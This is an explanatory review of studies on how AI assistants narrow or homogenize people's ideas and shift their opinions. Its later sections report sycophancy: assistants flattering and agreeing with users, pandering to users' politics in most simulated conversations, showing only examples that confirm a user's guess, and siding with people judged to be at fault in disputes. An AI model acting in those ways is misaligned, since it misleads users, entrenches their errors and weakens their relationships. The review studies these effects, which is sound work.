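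The last three columns show averages for everyone in each condition, scaled so that the result for people working alone is 1. When people were offered a finished answer, quality was 24% higher and they took 40% less time. When they were offered only ideas, their answers were slightly more diverse than those of people working alone, but no better. Small differences could be due to chance in groups of this size. The contrast still fits Doshi and Hauser's social dilemma, because the help that reduced the group's variety most also benefited individuals most.

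This experiment also supports the researchers' simulations of partial adoption. Even though people chose whether to use AI, diversity in all three conditions was within 0.03 of what the simulations predicted.

### The limits of asking for variety

Different users who ask an assistant for more varied ideas may get much the same list. Nguyen and colleagues' prompts asked for "creative and diverse ideas" and for a hypothesis that people would find surprising, but 20 answers from one model contained fewer than two distinct hypotheses on average.

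Prompts do more for one person who wants many ideas. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) found that GPT-4's product ideas were almost as varied as those from a group of students when it was prompted to work through steps before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) tested more models and methods on ideas for products that college students could buy for less than $50. Newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Chain-of-thought prompting, different personas or design constraints, and combining models from several companies all brought diversity close to the human level. So did generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100, although the models rarely suggested some kinds of product that people had thought of.

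Companies have good reason to use such methods, because the AI's ideas were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top 10% for customers' intention to buy. But the study measured variety only within one pool of ideas. If competing companies use the same methods with the same models, each may get a varied list of product ideas, but their lists may be much the same. Personas and constraints can prevent this only if they differ between companies.

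Encouraging users to be original may not prevent similar results either. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 promotional websites that graduate students had built with Lovable, a tool that turns written descriptions into working sites. Every student chose a different business, and the grading rewarded original designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". A clustering program still sorted 88% of the sites into six visual styles.

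Recordings of nine students thinking aloud as they worked suggest one reason. They mentioned originality in only 3.4% of their judgements about the sites, and they left some of the wishes they voiced out of their prompts, so the software filled in whatever was left open. Students' satisfaction with their sites and sense of control over them showed no relation to how unusual the sites were. Students also could not easily tell how unusual a design was without seeing the other 72.

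The study can't show how much of the similarity AI caused, because no group built sites without it. The students had all attended the same lecture on using AI tools, and earlier research had found that websites were becoming more alike long before AI could build them. The number of styles also ranged from three to twelve depending on the program's settings.

Coordinating suggestions across users is more promising than leaving each user to ask for variety. *Directed Diversity* used embeddings to choose prompts that were far apart in meaning, then distributed them among participants. The resulting messages differed more from one another than those written with random prompts or no prompts, and they were no worse in quality. A company that runs an assistant could do the same by varying the model, persona or starting ideas across users. Individual users can't arrange this because they don't know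 what the assistant has suggested to everyone else.

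## Does one person's own range of ideas shrink?

Researchers have studied the narrowing of individual thinking much less than the flattening of opinion across a population. Most experiments collect only one essay or story from each person, and even the fall in variety within college application essays is weak evidence of how many possibilities the applicants considered. More direct evidence comes from records of how people use assistants over months and from experiments that track how people look for information and ideas.

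### Habits of asking

For *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Shengqi Zhu, Jeffrey Rzeszotarski and David Mimno compared the tasks and phrasings in the first messages of 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. Among the 2,032 most regular users, the average number of different types after n sessions closely followed two curves:

task types ≈ 0.645n + 0.898

phrasing types ≈ 1.004 ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450

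By these formulas, a user has tried about 4 types of task and 2 types of phrasing after 5 sessions, and about 14 types of task but only 3 or 4 types of phrasing after 20.

The average distance between two users' phrasings stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one user's phrasings in successive sessions. Each user's phrasing therefore narrowed without becoming more like other users' phrasing.

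The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that the assistant caused the narrowing. People probably fall into similar habits when they write emails. Users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues take such differences as a sign that early attempts shape later ones, but a polite person would write "please" in both early and later sessions regardless. The habits also weren't permanent. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they phrased their first requests to the new model quite differently from their last requests to the old one.

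In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 to see what they used it for. A language model sorted each conversation into one of nine purposes, such as summarizing, and one of thirty subjects, such as entertainment. Individuals' use changed little. Use across the whole population changed more, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. Someone who tracked only the population's averages could have mistaken this difference for a change in individuals.

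One change within individual users does look like narrowing. The number of different purposes and subjects that users brought to Copilot fell by about 10% to 30% between the first and last quarters of their active days. But in WildChat, these numbers rose among users who were active on 25 days or fewer. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat has an unusually large share of heavy, skilled users and identifies individuals less reliably, so Copilot is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

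Even so, the decline in Copilot doesn't show that anyone's thinking narrowed. A person who stops asking Copilot about travel may have found a better way to plan trips. Users may also have had fewer conversations on later days, and so had fewer chances to bring up a new subject.

### One-sided questions

Someone can ask an assistant many questions and still explore only one side of an issue. *Generative Echo Chamber* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether chatting encourages this. In the study, 115 Americans researched a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. They used a conventional search engine, a chat system based on GPT-4, or the same chat system with references, assigned at random. All three tools drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents for each topic.

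The researchers then classified each query as favouring the participant's existing view, opposing it or taking no side. Most queries took no side. For each group, the researchers subtracted the share of opposing queries from the share of favouring ones. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chat system and 16.2 with a chat system that gave references. Participants in the chat groups made about 3.5 queries each, so 15 points is roughly one more favouring than opposing query for every two people.

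The one-sided questions had little effect on what people wrote. In all three groups, the share of sentences supporting the writer's original view exceeded the share opposing it by about 35 percentage points, and people's attitudes hardly changed. The balanced answers may have compensated for the slanted questions. But when participants later read one new article on each side, chat users favoured the article that matched their view more strongly than search engine users did. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 or 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 among search engine users.

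In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some participants a chat system that agreed with their opinion, and those participants asked even more one-sided questions. An assistant's answers can therefore affect what its user asks next.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

People also type slanted queries into search engines, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". But a search engine can only return existing pages, while an assistant can produce new examples to fit whatever the user believes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that such examples would mislead even a perfectly rational person who didn't know how the assistant chose them.

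Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which describes how belief in a hypothesis h should change after seeing an example d:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

The new belief is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability of seeing that example if the hypothesis were true.

Suppose Ana is trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers and has two candidates left, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers". The second is correct. To keep the arithmetic simple, say 10 sets fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second, including those 10. Ana is 80% confident in the first rule and tells the assistant so.

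If the assistant picks one of the 1,000 sets at random, there is a 99% chance that it will break Ana's rule and she will abandon it. If the assistant instead picks a set that fits her rule, such as 8, 10, 12, Ana will reason that this set had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under her rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the other. Her confidence rises to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.001) ≈ 0.998

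Ana's arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumed that the assistant picked at random from the sets that follow the real rule. It would have offered her a matching set whichever rule was true, so the example gave her no information.

Suppose 100 people start with the same beliefs as Ana. Eighty name the first rule, 20 name the second, and each receives an example that fits the rule they named. The 80 become almost certain of the wrong rule, and nearly all of the 20 become certain of the right one. The group's average confidence in the wrong rule is still 80%.

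Batista and Griffiths prove that individuals grow more certain while the group gets no closer to the truth. This holds for any set of hypotheses, as long as people name each hypothesis as often as their beliefs imply. The overall chance of seeing a given example then equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and the average belief stays the same.

The example also shows how narrowing each person's views can increase the differences between people. All 100 people began with the same doubts. Afterwards almost nobody had any doubts, but the group had split into two camps. In terms of the law of total variance, nearly all the variance had moved from within people to between them.

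To test the argument, the researchers gave 557 people a version of Wason's number puzzle in which the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, an assistant based on GPT-5.1 showed them another set of three numbers. The table compares four ways of choosing these sets.

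| What the assistant showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the assistant to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, but didn't tell it how to choose the sets. In that group, 11.8% of people found the rule.

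The clearest result is that people did about five times as well with random sets as with the default assistant. The difference between sets that fitted a guess and sets that broke it could be due to chance. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting sets. If those who left were the most confused, the advantage of random sets is somewhat smaller than it looks.

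About 70% of the people given random sets also failed to find the rule. Their confidence fell sharply, which suggests that many gave up one guess without finding another they believed.

A more important limitation is that nobody worked without an assistant. In Wason's original puzzle, people chose their own sets and mostly tested ones that fitted their guess, so an unaided group might have done as badly as the one with the default assistant. The experiment shows that the choice of examples matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether an assistant narrows people's search compared with thinking alone.

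### Judging suggestions instead of searching memory

People normally begin writing by searching their memory for something to say. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that search when an assistant offers text first. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set to favour one side, suggested how to continue. During the interview, the researchers replayed the writing session and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point.

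Many writers said the suggestions interrupted their search for ideas. They asked themselves whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen instead of what they thought about social media. One person recalled, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Some writers kept a suggestion as long as it didn't contradict what they planned to argue, and they still felt in control because they could delete it later.

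Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from one of the earlier social media experiments. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests that judging suggestions used up much of the time they saved. Topics that the assistant raised more often also took up more of the essays.

Sentences written with either version of the assistant covered a smaller area on a map of their embeddings than sentences written without an assistant. But the map pools everyone who had the same version, so it doesn't show whether each writer covered fewer topics. Each version also argued for one side, and an assistant without a fixed opinion might have raised a wider range of points.

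### Summaries instead of sources

People may also learn less about a subject when they use an assistant to study it. Shiri Melumad of the University of Pennsylvania and Jin Ho Yun of New Mexico State University compared language model summaries with web search in seven experiments. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports 10,462 participants in total.

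Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. In a later experiment, participants learned about healthy living from either ordinary Google results or Google's AI summaries. Those who read summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. Those who used web links wrote longer advice that differed more from other people's. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 independent evaluators, who didn't know how the writers had learned about the subject, found the advice based on summaries less helpful and less informative.

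To test whether the model had caused this result by leaving out useful facts, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same information as either a set of linked pages or a single summary. Summary readers still developed shallower knowledge. Yun's explanation, in a news release from his university, NMSU, is that search makes people compare sources and combine the information themselves, while a summary does this for them.

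These experiments come closer to measuring people's own thinking than studies of text written with on-screen suggestions do, because participants wrote their advice after they had finished learning. But shallower knowledge doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of ideas, since short advice can mention as many ideas as long advice, with less detail about each. The participants also had little reason to care about the imaginary friend's garden. In real life, someone who gets a quick answer about tomatoes might use the time saved to read about something else.

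### Ideas a person would not have found alone

An assistant can also suggest ideas its user would not have thought of. In Bhat and colleagues' interviews, one writer said they would not have considered misinformation or hate speech without the assistant's suggestions. Others disagreed with the assistant and worked out counterarguments they might not have developed otherwise. In Anderson and colleagues' brainstorming study, people's ideas covered more categories with ChatGPT than with a deck of cards.

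Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests wider exploration. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied the browsing records of 4,394 Americans who began using assistants regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. When they started, they visited more websites each week, not counting search engines and assistants, and the number stayed higher for several weeks.

The researchers also tracked 308 people in more detail in 2025. Assistant users visited an average of 20.8 sites in browsing sessions that combined an assistant with a search engine, compared with 17.1 when they used only search and about 6 when they used only an assistant. Assistant-only sessions were also shorter, and the difference between them and search-only sessions disappeared once the researchers accounted for session length and compared sessions by the same user. Combined sessions still included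 about two more sites than search-only ones.

Gholami and colleagues do not claim that assistants caused the wider browsing. People may use assistants for complicated tasks, such as planning a move, that would have taken them to many sites anyway. The number of sites visited is also a poor measure of the range of views a person encounters. Someone can visit ten online shops to compare kettles, or read arguments for and against a new law on a single page.

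### Weighing gains against losses

A person's range of ideas grows if an assistant adds more new ideas than she stops reaching on her own, and shrinks if it adds fewer. Suppose Ana could think of six arguments about closing the main street alone. With an assistant, she stops after four, but it gives her five she would have missed, so she considers nine. If she had stopped after one and accepted three from the assistant, she would have considered only four.

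An experiment that varied when people get help could estimate both how many arguments an assistant adds and how many of their own it keeps people from reaching. One group would list arguments alone for twenty minutes. A second would work alone for ten minutes and then use an assistant for ten, and a third would use it for all twenty. If the second group considers more arguments than the first, the assistant supplies arguments people would not have found by continuing alone. If the second group also considers more than the third, having help from the start keeps people from reaching some of their own ideas.

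A fourth group should use web search for all twenty minutes, because many people would use it if they had no assistant. Comparing assistants only with unaided thinking could make them appear to broaden people's ideas when they are only replacing an equally good or better source.

Researchers still need to count the arguments on each side separately, but participants can see an objection without considering it. With the assistant closed, researchers could ask participants to explain which arguments might change their decision and why, and count only those they can explain.

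A twenty-minute session on one question would also miss what people do with the time an assistant saves them. Researchers could randomly give some people access for several months and record the range of subjects and viewpoints they encounter from all sources, including books and conversations. A person could consider fewer arguments on each question but explore many more questions, so researchers would need to record both to tell whether her range had shrunk overall.

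## Do users' opinions move towards the assistant's?

An assistant that argues for one side of an issue can change its users' opinions as well as their writing. Initial evidence comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), one of the social media experiments that Sourati and colleagues cite. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others received suggestions from an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

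In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction, with both shifts about 0.2 standard deviations. The opinions people expressed in their posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations, so judging by the posts alone would overestimate how far the writers' beliefs had changed.

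Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced. The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating an opinion can make people stick to it. Afterwards, they asked participants to recall their earlier opinions, but the assistant seems to have affected those recollections too. The experiment therefore can't reliably show who changed their mind the most.

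Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, Jakesch and others published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. One group wrote without AI help. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

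People who received the assistant's suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone, on a scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The suggestions had a stronger effect than a list of the arguments, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested text, but their opinions shifted too. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, the participants who accepted nothing probably disagreed with the assistant more at the start than the others did, so their shift is harder to explain as agreement they already felt.

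In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote, so that any change could be measured directly. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In both cases, the opinions of people who used it moved towards its side, and people who wrote alone showed no such shift.

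Telling participants about the bias, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Roughly three quarters of the participants who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. Or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind more easily. This last explanation is the best fit for people who accepted none of the suggested text, unless the suggestions influenced what they typed themselves.

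### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

In both studies the researchers chose the assistant's side. An assistant can also influence opinion when neither its developers nor its users have given it a side.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

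On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the opinions of people who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and those of people who read GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, half the effect of the deliberately liberal summaries. The default summaries were therefore more favourable to liberal views than Wikipedia's text, which may not have been neutral itself.

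In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 1,500 people four questions about American policy and randomly decided, for each question, whether a person would first chat with a language model. The researchers picked models with strong leanings on the subject but didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, and two thirds of participants' messages only asked for information. After a chat, people were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. Interest in politics, news consumption and familiarity with language models made no clear difference.

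People with a chat window spent a median of 225 seconds on a question, compared with 16 seconds for people without one, so some of the change may have come from thinking for longer. The models were also chosen for their strong leanings, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in a typical conversation.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had people in the United Kingdom spend about ten minutes discussing aloud with GPT-4o whether feminism has gone too far (10 on their scale) or not far enough (0). Even when the researchers gave the model no position, its users moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough", relative to people who only recorded their own views. The model tended to flatter people and avoid challenging them. This was associated with how persuasive and agreeable they found the conversation, but not with how much they changed their minds.

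### From a shifted average to a flatter population

Most of these results are shifts in average opinion, which don't by themselves show whether people became more alike. Naaman told Science News that AI can homogenize "our thoughts", and also that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an election, which would require only a shift in the average.

A population becomes more alike if most people use assistants that lean the same way and the people who start furthest from the assistant's position move the most. A simple formula shows how the second condition works. If opinions after a conversation depend on opinions before it along a straight line, then

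Var(after) = b² × Var(before) + Var(scatter)

Here b is how far apart two people end up, on average, for each point between them at the start. Scatter is the variation in final positions among people who started at the same one. If b is 1, people who started in different places moved by the same amount on average, and if b is below 1, the gap between them shrank.

Frantzi and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate b. The table applies them to two people who started 4 points apart.

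| Condition | Average shift compared with no conversation | Expected gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | none | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o with no position | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o holding that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o holding that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 3.8 |

In the two middle rows, people who had disagreed with the model moved reliably more than those who had agreed with it. In the last row, the difference could be due to chance. The limits of the scale could explain some of this convergence, but the findings largely held when the researchers left out people with extreme opinions.

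The total variance may still not have fallen. Suppose it was 9 at the start. With b at 0.9, the first part of the formula is 0.81 × 9, or about 7.3, so scatter of 1.7 would cancel the reduction. Some people are persuaded and others become more set in their views, which adds scatter even while the two original sides draw closer on average.

The history summaries with a liberal slant moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by nearly the same amount, about 0.2 points each, so the average shifted but the gaps between the groups barely changed. Those with a conservative slant had a reliable effect only on conservatives, who moved further to the right. If everyone had read the conservative-slanted summaries, the gap between liberals and conservatives would probably have grown.

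When people can answer only yes or no, a shift in the mean also changes the variance, because the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. If an assistant raises agreement with its position from 50% to 55%, the variance falls by 1%. If it raises agreement from 30% to 35%, the variance rises by about 8%. An assistant that persuades people to adopt a minority view therefore makes the population more divided, at least until that view approaches a majority.

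The most direct evidence on whether opinions become less varied comes from *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. People who discussed the proposals changed their ratings by about one point on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. But their opinions became slightly more varied, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed.

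The increase was not reliably larger than among people who talked about travel (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that chatting makes people's opinions diverge, though better evidence against a large, general convergence. The result also differs from that of Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which an ordinary assistant brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that models which adapt to each user's views may have offset some of the convergence, but they didn't test this.

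The condition that assistants lean the same way has more support. *DeliberationBench* tested six models from six companies. Their effects on opinion differed significantly on only one of twelve topics, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Aldahoul and colleagues found more variety when they asked 31 models to answer as if they were voters. GPT-4o was liberal on nearly every issue, while Mistral Nemo was liberal on health care and abortion but conservative on gun control and policing. *DeliberationBench* probably deserves more weight here because it measured effects on real people rather than models' answers to a survey.

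The market for assistants could still split along political lines. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, has changed noticeably as American politics has shifted, while the other mainstream assistants tested have not. Openly partisan assistants have also begun to appear. If people choose assistants whose answers match their politics, the opinions of people with different politics could move towards different positions.

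None of these experiments shows that the shifts last. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, reading or conversation, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their participants' opinions was probably temporary.

### A pull towards the centre?

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* made the best-known case for convergence on 28 March 2026, in an article headlined "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes its historical argument that the printing press and TikTok let more people publish and gave radical voices a larger audience, whereas radio and television favoured elites and experts. Burn-Murdoch expects assistants to resemble radio and television.

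*Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, a summary by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, describes a comparison of assistants' replies with Americans' answers to the Cooperative Election Study, a large political survey. It reports that Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. GPT's replies would push most people slightly to the left, but would pull someone on the far left back towards the middle. Grok's would likewise pull someone on the far right towards the middle.

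Burn-Murdoch did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. In a critique for UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains that the users in the analysis were themselves language models, half of which had received opinions based on the survey. To estimate each user's final opinion, Burn-Murdoch averaged the starting opinion with the assistant's reply:

after = 0.8 × before + 0.2 × reply

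Under this formula, opinions always converge when everyone receives the same reply. Any two people end up 20% closer together, and the variance falls by 36%, whether the reply is moderate or extreme. If Carla, Dev, Emma and Farid start at 2, 4, 6 and 8 and all receive a reply at 10, they end at 3.6, 5.2, 6.8 and 8.4, which makes their opinions more alike but not much more moderate.

People who use different assistants can also converge under this formula, though less than people who share one. Suppose someone at 2 uses an assistant at 4, and someone at 8 uses one at 6. They end at 2.4 and 7.6, so the gap between them falls from 6 to 5.2. If they shared an assistant, it would fall to 4.8.

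The 20% weight needs its own evidence. Rosen-Birch objects that the study Burn-Murdoch cites for it tested models that were instructed to persuade, while most assistants are not. People may also resist arguments on subjects they care about, or shift by different amounts depending on their initial views. The analysis is therefore much more informative about where assistants' replies lie on the political spectrum than about how those replies affect public opinion.

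### Learning or established opinion?

Even if assistants pull people towards moderate and expert-approved positions, it is debatable whether that would be a loss. Roper (2026) reports in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* that the philosopher Dan Williams calls language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media took it away. Williams compares them to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, in which specialists would gather facts and explain them to citizens and officials.

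Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* notes that Lippmann's vision was elitist, since it aimed to put the public "in its place". The From Arse to Elbow blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) is similarly suspicious of the hope that AI will undo the harm of social media, and suggests that this hope appeals partly to journalists and commentators who have lost influence.

The objection is strongest where custom or power determines what counts as the centre. In the United States in the 1850s, many moderates wanted to stop slavery from spreading, and people who demanded its immediate abolition seemed extreme. An assistant that drew everyone towards the middle would have drawn abolitionists away from the better view. Expert agreement also settles some questions more fully than others. Scientists can establish by experiment whether a genetically modified crop is safe to eat, but not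 whether the state should execute murderers.

Defenders of assistants can argue that people who move towards a well-supported view have learned something. *DeliberationBench* offers some evidence for this. Its proposals came from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with the models, but not after chats about travel. However, deliberation also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the chats did not. Agreement with an informed public also doesn't prove that a position is correct.

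The *Science Advances* experiments are harder to explain as learning. If people had simply absorbed good arguments, a list of those arguments should have shifted opinions about as much as suggestions in the text did, but it shifted them less. Writing with suggestions might make people think harder about each argument, which would help explain the difference. Still, opinions moved towards whichever side the researchers had chosen, so the shift can't have depended on that side being right.

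Frantzi and colleagues found that GPT-4o also argued better for one side than the other. It addressed the reasons of 83% of users who disagreed when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough, but only 25% when it argued the opposite, and in that case it more often hedged or changed the subject. People might then move towards the position the model defends best, whatever its merits.

The researchers acknowledge another explanation, that there may be fewer good and widely accepted arguments for the second position. An experiment could test this by giving the model arguments for both sides that people had written and rated as equally strong. If the model still defended one side better, its training would be the likelier cause.

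## Do assistants that agree with their users drive people apart?

People who start on opposite sides can converge if an assistant gives them similar answers. But many assistants are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with, validate or flatter their users. If an assistant gives Ana reasons to keep the main street open to cars and gives Ben reasons to close it, the two could end up further apart than if they had never asked.

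On this view, each person's thinking narrows while the population spreads out. Suppose Carla, Dev, Emma and Farid again start at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each hears mostly arguments for their own side and moves one point further that way, so they end at 1, 3, 7 and 9. The average is still 5, but the gap between the two sides' averages has grown from 4 to 6 and the variance from 5 to 10. Each person may also have stopped considering the other side's positions.

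Assistants that agree with their users drive people apart only if they give opposing users different answers and those answers push users further in the direction they already lean. There is good evidence that the answers differ, but much less that ordinary assistants push users further.

### Different answers for different users

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users. A DeepSeek model played five characters, ranging from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment left-wing activist, who debated immigration, elections and vaccines with the assistants without stating their ideology outright. A character ended the conversation if it thought it had convinced the assistant or never would. The assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

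An assistant could easily agree with some of those views from both sides without contradicting itself. For example, the populist character argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, while the mainstream liberal character argued that medical professionals and regulators should determine whether vaccines are safe.

The assistants' factual answers varied less. After each conversation, the researchers asked the assistant whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT said "no" outright in about 60% to 70% of its answers to the most conservative character, compared with more than 85% for the centrist and liberal ones. When it answered less directly, it typically acknowledged "concerns" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said "no" to nearly every character.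 Its explanations of global warming did not visibly differ with the character's politics.

Recommendations differed more. Grok suggested conservative authors to the most conservative character over 90% of the time, but to the most liberal one less than 4%. Even if an assistant gives everyone the same facts, it could still recommend very different books to them.

Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real users do. They also looked for the same behaviour in 7,674 political conversations from WildChat. They scored the language of users and ChatGPT from −1 for liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to +1 for conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average, even among conversations on the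 same topic. This shows that ChatGPT tends to echo its users' wording, but an assistant can use someone's terms while disagreeing with them.

### Chatbots instructed to agree

Steve Rathje and colleagues tested the effect on people in three experiments with 3,285 participants, reported in the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control before and after a short chat. One group discussed the issue with the default GPT-4o, another with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version instructed to question them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

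Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. If people on both sides became 2.68 points more extreme, the gap between them would grow by 5.36 points. The rise in certainty also suggests that people took other positions less seriously, though certainty is only an indirect measure of narrowing.

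The ordinary chatbot, however, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. Iyer takes this as a sign that it wasn't behaving sycophantically. It may instead have been agreeable but mentioned enough facts from the other side to offset the effect.

The third experiment supports the idea that facts matter more than friendliness. Validating and questioning chatbots had different effects on extremity when they supplied facts, but not when they only expressed agreement or disagreement. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found something similar for ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants received information for or against the system in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own.

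Sycophancy can also affect how people see their private disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writers 51% of the time.

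The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a non-sycophantic chatbot or a sycophantic one, tuned to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. On a seven-point scale, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who used the other, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues also report in a 2025 preprint of the research that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or discuss their perspective. If both people in a quarrel took advice from such a chatbot, each could become more convinced that the other should apologize.

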